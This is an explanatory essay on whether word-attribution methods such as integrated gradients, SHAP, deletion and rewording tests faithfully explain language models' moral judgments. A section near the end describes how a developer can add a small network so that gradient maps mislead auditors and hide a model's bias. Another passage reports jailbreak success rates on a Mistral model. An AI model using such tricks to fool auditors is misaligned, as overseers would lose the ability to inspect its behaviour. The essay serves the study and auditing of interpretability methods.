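Suppose a longer version of the medicine prompt can include two further facts: that the medicine would cure the child, and that the child would die without it. If the medicine doesn't work, the theft achieves nothing, and if the child would recover anyway, it is unnecessary. A model might therefore move towards "justified" only when the prompt contains both facts. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when the prompt includes the corresponding fact and 0 when it does not. (In a real prompt, each fact would take up several tokens, and its score would be their sum.) The change in the answer contrast is then

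$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$$

On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal $\alpha$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the score is

$$S_{\text{IG}}(1) = \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The score for $x_2$ is the same. Neither fact alone would have added anything to the case for the theft, though a reader would naturally conclude from the scores that each supplied half of it.

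Other facts cancel each other out. Suppose a prompt can state that Ann took twenty pounds from Ben, and that Ben took twenty pounds from Ann, and asks whether one of them owes the other money. Either fact alone changes the answer from no to yes. Together they change it back to no:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2 x_1 x_2$$

The slope with respect to $x_1$ is now $1 - 2x_2$, and

$$S_{\text{IG}}(1) = \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0$$

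Both facts get a score of zero, so they would look irrelevant on a heat map, although deleting either one would reverse the answer.

The table compares these two rules with three others.

| How the model uses the two facts | Neither fact | One fact | Both facts | IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Adds them: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
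| Needs only one: $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Lets them cancel: $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Ignores them: $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The scores alone do not distinguish the first three rules from one another, or the last two from each other. A better path would not help, because the two facts play the same role as each other in every rule. Symmetry therefore requires their scores to be equal, and completeness fixes the sum, so both scores are 0.5 when the sum is 1 and 0 when it is 0. The Shapley value gives the same scores for the same reason.

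Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, discuss the rule $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which has the same outputs as the cancelling rule when each input is 0 or 1. IG again gives both inputs zero. Cai and colleagues suspect that this kind of cancellation is one reason IG did little better than chance at identifying the relevant parts of images for Swin-T, an image-recognition transformer. They suggest averaging over several paths. For Ann and Ben, a path that adds Ann's act first gives it +1 and Ben's act −1, and a path that adds Ben's first gives the opposite. An even average of the two is again zero, so an analyst would learn more by looking at the paths separately.

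IG scores also depend on inputs that no prompt can produce. For example, $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ agree for every combination of facts that a prompt could contain, since $1^2 = 1$ and $0^2 = 0$. But IG gives each fact 1/2 for the first function, and 2/3 and 1/3 for the second, because the functions differ at the halfway points along the path. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this because it applies only to networks that agree on every possible vector, including vectors that correspond to no word.

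In moral judgment, the weight of one fact often depends on another. A promise may stop counting once the other person has released you from it, and consent may matter only if the person who gave it understood the risks. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses. A fact can therefore score 0.5 even if the model would give it no weight on its own.

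### Guessing from the scores

People usually read word scores to infer something else about the model, such as what it would do if the child were slightly less ill. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many such questions, methods that are both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the question concerns the model's behaviour near the actual input, with the baseline further away. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that vary freely between the baseline and the input, a condition neural networks easily meet.

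An example with one input shows the idea of the proof. Let $x$ run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual prompt. In model A, the output equals $x$. In model B, the output rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the prompt, so any complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in $x$ from the prompt would raise the output of A and lower the output of B.

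An analyst who takes a positive score to mean "more of this would raise the output" is right about A and wrong about B, and the opposite reading reverses this. A coin toss would be right half the time on each model. Because the two models have identical scores, no rule for reading the scores can do better than that on both.

The argument extends to many inputs if the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one input. By linearity, each input's score for the model is the sum of its scores for the individual functions. IG and SHAP also satisfy dummy, so each function contributes only to the score of its own input. One can then choose how the model behaves near the prompt and adjust each function elsewhere until the scores take any desired values.

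The plain gradient gives the correct answer to this question, since the slope at $x = 1$ is positive for A and negative for B. IG does not, even though it satisfies the sensitivity axiom and the plain gradient violates it. The axioms were not designed for this question. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to decide exactly what they want to know about a model and then measure it by running the model on suitably altered inputs.

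A defender of word scores can reply that the theorem covers only certain inferences and shows only what might happen in a rich class of models. Model B exists mathematically, but trained language models may not resemble it. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training may give real networks structure that their theorem does not account for, and that attributions can be informative for linear models. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the IG score is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, from which one can calculate exactly how any change to that input would affect the output.

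*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) makes this reply precise. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the model's prediction alone does. If an analyst knows only that the model is a differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the function could do anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the analyst also knows that the slope changes slowly. For example, if the slope is 0.3 and can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, the output must rise by between 0.25 and 0.35 over the next unit. The paper proves its results for tabular data, not text, but an analyst would need the same kind of background knowledge for a prompt. To predict what happens when "prisoner" replaces "child", the analyst would need a bound on how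 much the slope can change over the whole distance between the two embeddings.

Some inferences come with guarantees. Data scientists often drop an input from a model because its SHAP scores are close to zero across a dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a function that depends on an input even though the input's SHAP score is zero at every data point. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on artificial combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can hide the dependence. If the analyst also calculates scores for those combinations, the inference becomes sound, because the scores are then all zero only if the function ignores the input. With text, however, mixing words from different prompts would mostly produce nonsense, and the guarantee would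 cover the model's behaviour on that nonsense too.

Attributions can fail for simple functions as well as complicated ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions in which a single group of inputs is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of individual ones. The product $x_1 x_2$ is also simple. If an analyst scored the cure and the danger of death as one group, the group would correctly get 1, but the analyst would first have to know that the two facts belong together.

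The theorem shows that satisfying the axioms does not guarantee that a method supports reliable inferences about a model. The scores might still be a good guide to actual language models.

### Ranking correlated inputs

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance, such as the claim that "dying" mattered more than "child", can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. A ranking is faithful if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attribution scores do, even if those scores are a poor account of the model. It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained. It is complete if it ranks every pair of inputs without ties, which is unrelated to whether the scores add up.

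The proof depends on one assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. It holds that for any two correlated inputs, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. A complete ranking must place one of the two inputs above the other, and if it is also stable, it must use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

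Caraker and colleagues' main example is lending. Income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, so a credit model can predict almost equally well by relying mainly on either. Retraining with a different random seed can change which one ranks as the leading factor, and therefore the explanation a rejected applicant receives. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. To address this, they recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties between interchangeable inputs. Retraining a large language model that many times would be too expensive for most people.

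The theorem does not affect a map of one fixed model. Ranking the words of the medicine prompt by that model's scores is faithful by definition, and the ranking does not need to stay the same after retraining. The theorem does affect general claims, such as "models trained on this data respond more to 'dying' than to 'child'", if different training runs disagree. Caraker and colleagues prove that they will disagree when training treats the correlated inputs alike. This condition is plausible for two columns in a table that measure nearly the same thing. It may not hold for "dying" and "child", which often occur together but mean different things, so one would have to retrain the model to see whether the ranking changes.

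Attributions can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make equivalent predictions and finds large differences in attribution between types, such as decision trees and linear models, even when they are trained on the same data. Attributions also varied noticeably among neural networks, which the paper's theory does not explain.

### What the axioms leave out

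The axioms concern functions that take in numbers and return a number, and they would apply unchanged to a model that prices car insurance. They don't involve reasons, concepts or values, so a method can satisfy every axiom without its scores corresponding to anything a person would recognise as a consideration.

The score for "child", like the score for "Stealing", combines all of the word's effects. The word might have pushed the model toward "justified" because the model represents children as vulnerable, or because sentences about dying children tend to continue sympathetically. Completeness requires these effects to add up to the correct total, but no axiom requires an attribution method to separate them.

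The axioms do not guarantee that the scores reveal a model's values, because those values are part of the function $F$, which the axioms take as given. A general tendency to excuse people that was already present at the baseline would not appear in any word's score. Other differences in values would change the scores, but the scores would not show that values were the cause. If one model gives "child" twice the score that another does, it might care more about children, or all its contrasts might be twice as large, in which case linearity would double every score.

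Implementation invariance goes further and prevents the scores from reflecting how a model reached its answer, except where this changes the output for some input. Suppose one model works out who would be harmed and weighs the harms against each other, while another looks up its verdicts in an enormous table. If their outputs agreed on every possible input, their scores would have to be identical. This requirement is sensible for finding out which inputs move the verdict, but it means the scores can't show whether a model considered the child's interests, since the two models could differ in that and still receive the same scores.

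## How can one test whether the highlighted words mattered?

If "child" has a high score in the medicine prompt, one would expect the model to lean less towards "justified" without that word. An analyst can check this by changing the prompt and running the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. The simplest change is to delete the word.

### Deleting words

The deletion test removes the highest-scored words and measures how far the answer moves. In the invented scores for the medicine prompt, "child", "dying" and "medicine" favoured "justified" most, in that order. Suppose that deleting them one after another gave these results:

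| Deleted | What the model reads | Answer contrast | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally | 0.7 | |
| child | Stealing medicine for a dying is morally | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| child, dying | Stealing medicine for a is morally | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| child, dying, medicine | Stealing for a is morally | −0.4 | 1.1 |

Researchers call each drop the comprehensiveness of the deleted words, and a large drop suggests that the words mattered. The average drop, here (0.4 + 0.9 + 1.1) / 3 = 0.8, is the area over the perturbation curve. To test sufficiency, the analyst keeps the highlighted words, deletes the rest of the description and checks whether the answer survives. If "medicine dying child is morally" gave a contrast of 0.5, the loss would be only 0.2, and the three words would be nearly sufficient. Many studies measure these changes using the answer's probability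 instead of the contrast.

"Stealing" had a score of −1.1, so deleting it should raise the contrast. An analyst who ranked the words by the absolute size of their scores would delete it first, and the rise would cancel part of the drops from later deletions. Words that favour the answer and words that oppose it therefore need separate tests.

Deletion tests are still common. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses one on a safety classifier that explains its verdicts by pointing to parts of the prompt. Deleting one of those parts lowered the probability of an "unsafe" verdict, and deleting all of them lowered it further. But a classifier's confidence may drop whenever text is removed, so one also needs to measure the effect of deleting the same number of random words.

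*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) applies this comparison to the sentences of reasoning that ten large models wrote before answering questions. For one model on a set of commonsense questions, deleting the supposedly important sentences gave a high comprehensiveness score of 0.95, but those sentences beat random ones only 19 per cent of the time. Across 120 combinations of model, task and measure, the raw score and the comparison with random sentences led to different verdicts in 53, and the raw score was more favourable in 49 of those.

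A small drop can also mislead. If a prompt said the child was dying and also said she had a week to live, deleting either statement might change nothing, because the other would still convey the danger. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identifies such redundancy as a major reason explanations of language models fail. It proposes crediting each part of the prompt only for information that the rest does not supply. Under that rule, both statements would get almost no credit, even though the danger to the child might have decided the answer. The analyst would have to delete both statements together to find out.

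### Prompts with holes

The main objection to deletion is that it produces text unlike anything the model normally reads, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution input. "Stealing for a is morally" is a broken sentence rather than a description of a less sympathetic theft, so the contrast may fall because the model handles broken sentences badly.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises attempts to meet this objection, which is older than today's chatbots. ROAR retrains the model on the damaged inputs, so that they no longer differ from its training data. ROAD instead fills the gaps, because the shape of a gap can reveal the answer. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model to handle inputs with missing pieces. After retraining, however, the analyst is testing a different model, and Basu and Chakraborty point out that someone auditing a system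 wants to know about the model people actually use.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* builds the objection into its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a chosen set of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. By this standard, a deletion test on an ordinary chatbot is not a valid test of faithfulness. That may be too strict for text, since chatbots' training data includes plenty of carelessly typed text. Some deletions also leave the prompt fluent. Removing "dying", for example, leaves "Stealing medicine for a child is morally", which describes a different case.

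Basu and Chakraborty leave the model alone and damage the input in two ways. In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and gives an empty review 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72. The two words have kept most of the signal:

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

The highlighted words do better than 46 of 50 random selections of the same size, a win rate of 92 per cent. The second version of the test fills the gaps with words from other reviews, which gives "gorgeous a seductive an". The probability is then 0.61, the share of the signal kept is 0.39, and the win rate falls to 68 per cent.

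Choosing between deleting words and filling the gaps can reverse a conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the words that received the most attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86 per cent with deletion and 43 per cent with filled gaps. For a Qwen model on the same task, both versions gave about 77 per cent, which is much better evidence that the highlighted words mattered. The highlighted words did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 deletion set-ups, and most of those 18 used gradients. Neither version produces natural text, so agreement between them reduces but does not remove the worry about damaged inputs.

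### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests can make unfair comparisons between attribution methods. To avoid deleting words outright, they rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and treat each one as the probability of keeping that word. They replace the embeddings of the words that aren't kept with zeros and repeat the random draw several times. A method that gives high scores to every word keeps more of the text and does better for that reason alone.

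Huang and Chan found that this had distorted earlier comparisons. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, compared with 18 for IG. Random scores also did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089), although they contain no information about the model.

Their remedy is to choose in advance what share of the words to keep, $\pi$, and to raise every score to a power $\alpha$ that produces this share on average:

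$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$. Suppose four words have scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The words' ranking by score stays the same, and a rival method adjusted to the same average keeps the same amount of text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent.

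With this correction, attribution methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan do not know why. The tasks may need a lot of context, or the methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that replacing some embeddings with zeros still makes the text unnatural.

Their test has a further problem with moral prompts. It measures how far the probabilities of all possible next words move, so a shift from "justified" to "acceptable" counts as much as an equally large shift from "justified" to "wrong". An analyst interested in the verdict could keep the test's control for the amount of text but measure the answer contrast instead.

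### Random weights and planted cues

One can also change the model and leave the prompt as it is. Suppose an analyst replaces all of a language model's parameters with random numbers, which erases what it learned about children, medicine and theft. If the map still highlights "dying child", the highlighting can't be due to anything the original model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this check for image recognition. They randomised networks one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradients changed a good deal, but Guided BackProp, a popular method at the time, produced nearly the same map from a randomised network as from a trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any learning.

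With IG and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible regardless of the gradients. In text, a word with a large embedding could stay highlighted for the same reason. A heat map that shows only the size of the scores would hide the scrambled signs.

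In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their examples. This changed the maps from integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, but the maps still followed the shapes in the images closely enough that an analyst could mistake them for sensible explanations.

Researchers still use the check, but its result depends on how they compare the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image-recognition transformer, randomising the weights changed IG's maps more than any other method's. By one common measure, the network's built-in map hardly changed (a similarity of 0.96), but the top tenth of its highlighted patches overlapped with the original's no more than expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one popular similarity measure because earlier work found that it can stay high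 after randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a method can pass the check and still be uninformative for the purpose at hand.

A more demanding check is to plant a cue in the prompt and see whether the method ranks it highly. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, added "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to 240 instructions chosen to draw out gender stereotypes. Their method, ConceptX, ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases. TokenSHAP, which scores every token, did so in fewer than a tenth. ConceptX had some advantages in this comparison because it ignores words such as "the", which left fewer candidates to rank, and because its best version scored words specifically by how much they made the reply resemble the word "woman" or "man".

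A planted cue is a fair test only if it affected the answer. Amara and colleagues found lower scores for the gender word in GPT-4o mini than in two other models and concluded that the model relied on it less, but the method could instead have missed a real effect. To tell which happened, one has to run the prompt with and without the cue. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) plants hints in questions and compares each concept's effect on the answer with how often the model's own written explanation mentions it. Agreement was weak, at 0.27 for one model and 0.34 for another, with wide margins of error. It rose to 0.87 and 0.92 when the system removed influential concepts that the explanations had left out. The same comparison would work with word scores in place of mentions.

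### Changing the case and keeping the sentence

Replacing "child" with "man" gives "Stealing medicine for a dying man is morally". The wording is as natural as before, and only the dying person's age has changed. Such rewording avoids most of the problems caused by the gaps that removing words leaves. It also comes closer to answering the question people usually have, whether the child's age made a difference.

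One changed reply proves little, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently twice. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore collect many replies to the original prompt and to each altered version. They measure how much the original prompt's replies differ from each other, and how much those replies differ from the altered prompt's. The altered word matters if the second difference is clearly larger. In one of their examples, the reply to a request for legal advice is sensitive to a person's name, which should be irrelevant. They replace each word with its closest neighbours in the embedding space. "Child" might become "kid", which tests the wording but keeps the age the same. To test whether age matters, someone has to choose a replacement that changes it.

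ConceptX automates part of this test. It picks out words with a rich meaning, such as most nouns and verbs, by looking them up in ConceptNet, a large network of general knowledge. It then creates many versions of the prompt, each of which keeps some of these words. Depending on the variant of the method, it deletes the other words, replaces them with neutral alternatives that GPT-4o mini suggests, or replaces them with antonyms. The model answers every version, and a word scores highly if replies are more similar to the original reply when the word is present. The score approximates a Shapley value, but it is based on the similarity of whole replies instead of the probability of a single token.

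Amara and colleagues tested the scores by editing the highest-scoring word. In film reviews, deleting it changed the predicted probability of the review's sentiment by about 0.25, compared with 0.13 for a random word. With Gemma, TokenSHAP did better than every version of ConceptX. They attribute this to words like "not", which ConceptX ignores. ConceptX would also ignore "for" in the medicine prompt, although the child's role in the theft depends on that word.

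They also used ConceptX on 1,113 prompts designed to make a Mistral model produce harmful replies. The figures are the share of these prompts that succeeded.

| What was done to the prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.463 |
| Deleted a random word | 0.383 |
| Deleted TokenSHAP's top word | 0.312 |
| Deleted ConceptX's top word | 0.242 |
| Deleted the word GPT-4o mini blamed | 0.233 |
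| Added a reminder to behave responsibly | 0.223 |

ConceptX roughly halved the success rate, but deleting a random word produced over a third of that reduction, so some of the benefit came from breaking up the sentence. The 0.242 came from the variant that scores words by deleting them. The variant that uses neutral replacements lowered the rate only to 0.281, so keeping the text fluent did not help here. Asking another model which word was responsible worked slightly better than either variant.

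In ConceptX, a concept is a single word. But a consideration may take a whole sentence to state, or may only be implied, so testing whether it mattered means rewriting the case.

### Moral dilemmas told in other ways

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this for 302 dilemmas in which a model must keep or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. They rewrote each dilemma in up to three ways without changing the available actions. They stated the good that breaking the rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family".

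Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, stating the benefits had the largest effect on the models. But in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, involving family or friends moved people most, by 12.2 points, compared with 10.5 for describing the suffering and 8.3 for stating the benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did.

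The benefits were often implied already. Readers can infer that killing the gang's leader saves lives, yet adding words that said so still shifted the verdicts. Word scores for the original dilemma could not have revealed this effect, because they cover only the words in the prompt.

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, so some of the shift could come from the extra text rather than its content. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) includes this control. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini, a Google model, rewrote each post in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1 and three other models judged who was at fault. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

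| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None, same prompt again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| Irrelevant details or a missing sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| A different style of narration | 24.3% |

Irrelevant edits changed no more verdicts than chance did, but telling the story differently changed about a quarter of them. Third-person narration changed the most, 27.3 per cent, but 21.3 per cent changed even when the story stayed in the first person and lost only the forum's special vocabulary and format. Much of the effect may therefore come from the story no longer sounding like a Reddit post. That difference is not in any single word, so a heat map of the original post could not show it.

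The persuasive remarks changed barely more verdicts than chance would, but the changes were directional. When the narrator added that most people thought they had overreacted, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. Narrators who defended themselves also drew more blame. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish to drink caffeinated tea. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the rewrites, verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable, changing 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for verdicts against the other person.

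The instructions affected the verdicts as much as the story did. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unaltered posts. An analyst who rewrites a dilemma therefore has to keep the question and the answer format fixed, or the comparison will mix the effect of the rewrite with the effect of the instructions.

### What rewording adds and what it costs

Rewording the prompt measures what happens when the case itself is different, which a gradient does not. It can also distinguish between rules that give identical IG scores, such as the possible rules for combining the cure and the danger of death. Running the model with neither fact, each fact alone, and both shows which rule it follows. Rewording also works on models whose parameters are secret, because it requires only their replies.

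Testing changes to a prompt takes many more model runs than computing a gradient. Sauter and Schirmer asked for 60 answers to each version of a dilemma, using three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions. With 302 dilemmas and 585 rewritten versions, that comes to about 53,000 answers per model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts. The number of combinations doubles with each additional consideration, so testing them all soon becomes impossible, and ConceptX samples from them instead.

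Rewording a prompt tests only the considerations an analyst thinks to vary. An analyst who never suspects that point of view matters will not rewrite the story in the third person. Even a careful rewrite can change several things at once. Replacing strangers with "your family" makes the hostages closer to the decision-maker, but it may also make the reader imagine children among them. Gradients can help an analyst choose which words to vary, and rewording can then establish whether those words mattered. Neither method identifies which parts of the network are responsible, because that requires intervening on the model's components.

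### How people read the shading

People can misread even a correct saliency map. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 people sentences with randomly shaded words. Each person gave 150 ratings of how important a given word had been to the model. Only the shading was relevant, but people also rated short words as less important, and gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and words that expressed strong sentiment. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

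In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues confirmed the effect of word length with 100 new participants and sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that the shading of one word changes how important the next word seems. In a common phrase such as "New York", a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important. Between unrelated words, a dark neighbour could make a word seem less important. When the shading showed a real model's scores instead of random ones, the pattern was different, but neighbouring words still had an effect. If people read "dying child" as one phrase, shading on "dying" could make them overestimate the role of the child's age.

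Basu and Chakraborty checked whether plausible maps are also more likely to be faithful. They compared the win rates of highlighted words with how closely those words matched the ones human annotators had marked as reasons for the answer. For three models, they found no correlation.

### Models altered to mislead

Every problem so far could arise by accident, but a developer who expects an audit could also try to make the gradients misleading. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed that this is possible by combining a language classifier with a small second network that dominated the gradients but had almost no effect on the predictions. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the combined model gave the same answer as the original 99 per cent of the time, but the first word of the sentence now had the highest gradient score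 in 99.5 per cent of cases, up from 8.3 per cent. The same technique also hid the gender bias of a model that guessed people's professions from their biographies.

IG was much harder to manipulate because two models that compute nearly the same function tend to get similar IG scores. The first word ranked highest in only 2.8 per cent of the reviews, but the figure rose to 47.8 per cent when Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have small gradients. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that explanation maps for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, can also be redirected to chosen regions while its predictions stay the same.

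Tests that change the prompt are harder to manipulate in this way. The altered classifier still based its predictions on the same words as before, so deleting the first word of a review would usually have had little effect on the prediction, and changing "he" to "she" in a biography could still have exposed the bias.

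## Why do the scores go wrong on language models?

Gradient scores can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the model. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues removed the highest-scored tokens from story passages and measured how much the log-probability of the correct last word fell in Llama-3.2 3B. A larger drop is better. It fell by 0.23 with random scores, 0.69 with IG and 1.12 with gradient times input. IG did much worse than gradient times input, even though it satisfies all six axioms and takes about twenty times as much computation as a single gradient.

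### Choosing a baseline for text

IG needs a baseline, and text has no natural one. A vector of zeros is not the embedding of any token, so a chatbot never received one in training. Padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a fixed length, are also unsuitable because the model never learned to treat them as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises this objection for all autoregressive models, which write one token at a time from left to right.

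Steerling-8B, the model in that paper, is a diffusion language model, so its mask token can serve as a baseline. During training, masks replace a random share of the words, from almost none to almost all, and the model learns to restore them. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also relies on masks. It compares the model's internal activity with and without the prompt, so the scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. It repeats this calculation at each step as the model fills in its reply.

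A trained mask solves only part of the problem. In training, each position holds either a mask or a word, never a blend, so the intermediate points on the IG path are still unfamiliar to the model. A mask also marks a word as unknown rather than absent. If a mask hid "dying" in the medicine prompt, the model could still infer from "medicine" that the child was probably sick. "Dying" might then get a small score even if the model would answer differently about a healthy child.

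The baseline can also matter inside a single layer. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) measured how much each token contributed to every other token in the layers of BERT, an older language model. They did this once for the whole layer and once by combining separate scores for its attention heads and its feed-forward block. How well the two results agreed depended mainly on the baseline for the attention heads. The best choice was the embedding of the token that receives the information. But with that baseline, the token's contribution to itself is zero by construction, so they had to estimate it another way.

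Work on images also suggests that the baseline deserves more attention than the path. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) examines methods that replace IG's straight line with curved paths from image generators. The curved paths did not consistently help, and averaging over many random baselines worked best. Random baselines are harder to justify for text because random vectors don't correspond to any word.

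### The path from zero

Halfway between a zero baseline and the medicine prompt, every embedding has half its normal length, and the input doesn't correspond to any sentence. Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients at several points on such a path. About one per cent of the way along, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, and they shrank roughly exponentially with token position. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern approached that of the ordinary gradient only near the real prompt.

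IG averages over the whole path, so the large gradients near the start dominated the result. In the sentence Liu and colleagues examined, IG scored the opening tokens so highly that it obscured the word that decided the prediction. The gradient at the real prompt highlighted that word clearly. Completeness doesn't prevent this problem, because the scores can add up to the right total even if each word's share depends on how the model handles nearly empty input.

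Image models have a similar problem. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, describe a typical path as a flat stretch, a stretch where the output changes quickly, and a plateau. Gradients are noisier on the flat parts, so their method spreads the credit more evenly there. When they altered images slightly, their scores were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. But their average lead was only 0.44 per cent on tests of faithfulness, which measure whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the prediction.

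### Attention sinks

The early tokens dominate near the baseline because language models attend heavily to them regardless of their content. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that an attention head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to it.

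Sinks also affect gradients at the real prompt. When Liu and colleagues had a model continue a random series of numbers, the earliest numbers had raised scores, which they attribute to sinks.

"Stealing" is the first word of the medicine prompt. Many models place a special token before the text, and it may receive most of the attention that goes to early tokens, but "Stealing" is still one of the earliest. A high score on "Stealing" could therefore be due to the theft or to the word's position. An analyst could check by rearranging the sentence as "For a dying child, stealing medicine is morally". If the high score moved to "For", position would be the likely cause.

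### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a raw score for each earlier token, and softmax turns these scores into weights. Suppose a head at "morally" divides its weight between two tokens, and the raw score for "dying" is 4.6 higher than the other token's, which gives "dying" a weight of 0.99. The slope of that weight is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so a gradient predicts that lowering the raw score by 9.2 would reduce the weight by about 0.09. The weight would actually fall by 0.98, to 0.01. *AtP* (2024), a study of gradient shortcuts for finding important components, avoids this error by recomputing the attention weights.

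The gradient can also vanish when no weight is close to 0 or 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the slope of an output logit $z$ with respect to the raw score $a_j$ of token $j$:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

Here $s_j$ is the token's attention weight, and $g_j$ measures how strongly the logit responds to that weight. Suppose "dying" and "child" each have a weight of 0.5, and both supply the information that a child is in danger. Then $g_j$ is the same for both tokens, so the slope is zero. If an analyst blocks the head's access to either token, all the weight moves to the other and the output stays the same. Blocking both would move the weight to a token without this information, and the output could change a lot.

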